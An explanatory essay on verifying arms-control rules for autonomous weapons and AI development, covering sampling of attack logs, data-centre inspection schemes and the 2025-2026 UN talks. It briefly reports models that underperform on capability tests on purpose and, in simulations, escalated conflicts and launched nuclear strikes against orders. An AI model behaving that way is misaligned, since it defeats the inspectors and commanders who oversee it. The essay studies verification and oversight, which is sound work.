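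The US government has preferred to define autonomy by how a weapon is used. The United States (2020) gave the talks the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area without identifying a tank. In a 2024 submission, the United States added that definitions based on technical criteria could become obsolete. This is a reasonable worry, but a definition based on use makes a missile's wreck much less informative, because the examiner also needs to know what the operator did before launch.

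The chair also distinguished a class of targets, which for the Tern would be fuel trucks, from a specific group the attackers have picked out, such as one military formation. A system that chooses for itself within a class still counts as autonomous. This distinction helps in assessing the Zaporizhzhia strike, where it was unclear how much the drone had decided. If the Molniya was looking for propane tanks in general, it would count as autonomous. If its operators had singled out the tanks at that one petrol station, it might not. It may not be possible to tell from the code alone which of these happened.

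Limits on area and time are easier to check from outside. The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. If the owner had declared a limit of two hours and a Tern attacked after five hours, the defenders' radar tracks could prove a violation. But the draft didn't require states to disclose their limits, and the defenders would need a declared limit to compare the tracks with.

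Usage records can't show that a model stays below a capability limit, so a state that wants to check compliance has to do so at the data centre.

### Drawing records at random

After a long war, a treaty body could not study every attack. It could draw some records at random and examine those closely. The arithmetic is the same as for a sample of wrecks. If 5 percent of the logged attacks break the rule and the treaty body examines 60 records, its chance of catching at least one violation is

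1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

or about 95 percent. This assumes that the log is much longer than the sample. If the log contained only 200 attacks, 60 records would be nearly a third of it, and the chance would be about 97 percent.

The number of records to check depends much more on the share of violations than on the length of the log. If only 1 percent of the attacks break the rule, a sample of 60 records has about a 45 percent chance of including a violation, and the treaty body needs about 300 records for a 95 percent chance. The treaty body should also draw the sample only after it holds the hashes of all the recordings. Otherwise the owner would know which records to alter before sealing them.

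The calculation covers only logged attacks. Suppose Terns made 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without anyone's order. If recorders failed at random in a tenth of all attacks, about 5 percent of the remaining records would still show violations, so the result would hardly change. The result would change a great deal if the owner left out only the attacks that broke the rule.

| Violations left out of the log | Share of logged attacks that break the rule | Chance that 60 records catch one |
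|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 95% |
| 25 of 50 | 2.6% | 79% |
| 40 of 50 | 1.0% | 47% |
| All 50 | 0% | 0% |

The treaty body can avoid much of this problem by drawing its sample from a list the owner didn't make. Suppose the defenders have documented 300 of the 1,000 attacks, and were equally likely to notice attacks that broke the rule and attacks that didn't. The body picks 60 attacks from the defenders' list and asks the owner for the matching records. For each sampled attack that nobody ordered, the owner must produce a record that shows the violation, produce a false one, or produce nothing. If the seals make false records detectable, the chance that the sample includes a violation the owner can't explain away is again about 95 percent, however many attacks the owner left out of the log.

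The weak point is then how reliably the defenders noticed attacks. If they noticed the forbidden attacks only half as often as the others, the figure falls to 79 percent. A missing record still doesn't prove a violation.

The reviewers also have to recognise the violations they see. If they recognise only half, they need about 120 records to get back to 95 percent.

### Checking a ceiling on model ability

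*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's development and mass deployment of powerful models. It covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. An inspecting state would have to confirm that a data centre's owner has described its declared work accurately, and that no undeclared work is happening there or in a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence.

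| Layer | Evidence it would supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Traces of what each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | An estimate of how much computing took place | Unsolved technical problems; the analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
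| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from agents, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries have difficulty checking it |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. Until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably evade the chip features, taps and sensors.

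If the layers worked, they would help measure capability gains by establishing which model a data centre is actually running. An inspector could give every declared model the same tests and know that the owner had not tested one version and deployed another. The tests would still have the usual weaknesses, such as the possibility that a model does badly on purpose. Baker and colleagues also stress that a model can score below an agreed limit and still be unsafe if the limit chosen does not correspond to the danger.

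The scheme would be of little use against the Tern because the scheme deliberately exempts small-scale computing. A program that recognises fuel trucks probably takes far fewer chips to train than a leading general-purpose model, so a state could comply fully with a limit on large data centres and still put autonomous targeting on thousands of cheap drones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with the location of the chips. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but the owner has to let the inspectors in. Newly made chips could instead report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, provided nobody can extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself.

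The inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. In "compute accounting", the data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors check parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The owner has to show that the unchecked chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Inspectors confirm 18 million, which leaves 3.6 million unchecked. If a forbidden run takes 5 million, this data centre can't have carried it out alone. But three such data centres would together have 10.8 million unchecked chip-hours, enough for two forbidden runs. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart regard training spread over many sites as a serious difficulty, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

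One of the more promising ideas is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with each other. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow one to the outside. The group could still serve users but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run, and nobody would need to read the owner's code to check this.

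These methods measure computing, which is only a rough proxy for ability. Scher and Thiergart chose training size as an example partly because policymakers already use it, including in the EU's AI Act. That law does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. They list better algorithms among the core difficulties. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computing, a limit set last year permits a more capable model this year, with no change in the amount of computing recorded.

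Keeping track of a model after training is harder still. To check how people use it, inspectors would need to know about every copy. A company or army could run one copy for customers and another in secret for its own staff, and the secret copy would produce no user complaints or public incident reports. Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to secure the data centre so that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't leave it, and then to watch the centre closely.

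They write that states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, even though the vast majority of their methods need years of research, because physical access can often replace missing technology. A government that lets inspectors walk through its data centres doesn't have to wait for a secure chip, but few governments would allow that without much stronger political reasons than they have now.

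### The objections

Military AI adds difficulties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares military AI arms control with nuclear arms control, which it describes as a success. Its example is two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can distinguish a piloted Tern from an autonomous one in the same way.

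Fujimoto and Benz go further, arguing that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if two states let today's language models help make their military decisions. In simulations, such models have suddenly escalated conflicts and launched nuclear strikes against orders, and nobody can currently verify in advance that a model won't do this. The argument is persuasive for promises about future behaviour, but a duty of human control over each attack requires less verification, because the inspector only needs to establish what happened in past attacks.

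A common objection is that transparency exposes weaknesses. Even a few recordings of Tern attacks would show how well the camera works at dusk. Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on what they will share, such as logs, code, training data or model weights, and to use methods that protect privacy. Delaying access would also help, though less for a state that expects to fight again with the same drones.

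Rapid software updates are a bigger problem for some rules than for others. Negotiations take years, so a treaty that listed forbidden programs would be out of date before anyone signed it. A treaty that required a human order for each attack wouldn't need rewriting whenever the software changed. A ban based on capability would require inspectors to examine each new version, which would be unworkable for a drone that changes as often as the Geran.

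Fujimoto and Benz's most discouraging precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the work. They expect military AI to be harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly. The comparison seems right for the development of AI weapons, since secret laboratory work may leave nothing for an opponent to find, but it seems less apt for their use because drones regularly crash in enemy territory.

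Armed groups and individuals outside any agreement won't keep sealed logs for a treaty body, so investigators will have to rely on wreckage. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons.

Even with good records, states have to choose how much doubt to accept. Suppose 2 percent of attacks that comply with the treaty leave a record that looks suspicious, perhaps because of jamming. A treaty body that examines 60 records from a fully compliant state will find at least one suspicious record about 70 percent of the time. If it accuses the state each time, it will soon lose the support of honest members.

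The body could instead require four suspicious records before making an accusation. It would then accuse an honest state only about 3 percent of the time. But if 5 percent of a state's attacks broke the rule, the body would accuse that state only about 60 percent of the time. Examining more records would improve both figures but would be more intrusive. Governments cannot calculate whether a false accusation is worse than a missed violation.

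A treaty can at least discourage obstruction. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the refusing state had something to hide, as they do in nuclear inspections.

Fujimoto and Benz reply to the sceptics that these obstacles make the problem more urgent. They acknowledge that the politics are bad, citing the February 2026 expiry of New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads. They think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. States could start with confidence-building measures, which increase openness without restricting anything. For example, the Tern's owner might tell its neighbours whenever it fields a new guidance program. Nobody could fully check the announcements, but the owner would be embarrassed if someone recovered a wreck with an unannounced program.

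### The law as it stands

Existing rules for autonomous weapons mostly leave the evidence with the state that owns the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments. The directive applies to fielding and employment as well as design and testing, and it covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. This gives the department grounds to track a weapon's abilities after it enters service. But the directive is internal, so other governments will learn about an improvement only if the United States tells them or they recover the weapon.

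The CCW experts' draft of December 2025 had a similar limitation, because states would examine themselves and nothing in the draft obliged them to show the results to anyone else. It called for states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Such a review would be excellent evidence of a capability gain, because it would record when the change was made and what the owner expected it to do. The draft also required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken the laws of war.

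The experts argued for months over whether to mention traceability, which here would mean being able to reconstruct how a system came to attack a target. In practice, that requires records. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that participants in a January 2026 meeting wanted the draft to include previously agreed language on traceability, predictability and reliability. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September, omits all three, along with explainability and any reference to design and development. The organisation blames Russia, the United States and some other states for weakening the text.

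The chair had already made cuts to win over reluctant governments. According to a transcript of the previous day's session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had deleted a paragraph because delegations could not agree on how binding it should sound. Under this paragraph in the December draft, states were not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully. He had also reduced another paragraph to its essentials to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". Judging by the order of the paragraphs, this was the one about investigating incidents.

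One requirement that a log could help to check seems to have stayed in the text. On the last day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to keep an assurance that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters. That evening, Türkiye insisted in a statement that the text's paragraph on mission parameters didn't rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised, so the text still had such a paragraph. If every Tern stored each change to its orders and who made it, an inspector could check compliance for each attack.

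Türkiye also declared that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. A week later, Russia said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that each state should decide for itself what forms human control takes. If governments follow both positions, each may keep different records or none, and outsiders will have no common standard for comparing the records.

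The CCW works by consensus, so a majority can't overrule these objections. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed such negotiations before the convention's review conference in November. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to KPBS.

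The conference agreed on a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an international instrument and will also recommend whether it should be binding. The decision therefore produces no new evidence about anyone's weapons for now. The experts could still restore the language on traceability or add a duty to preserve records, but any state that opposed this in September can oppose it again. The conference was also supposed to review how states carry out the existing convention, but disagreements over procedure prevented the review.
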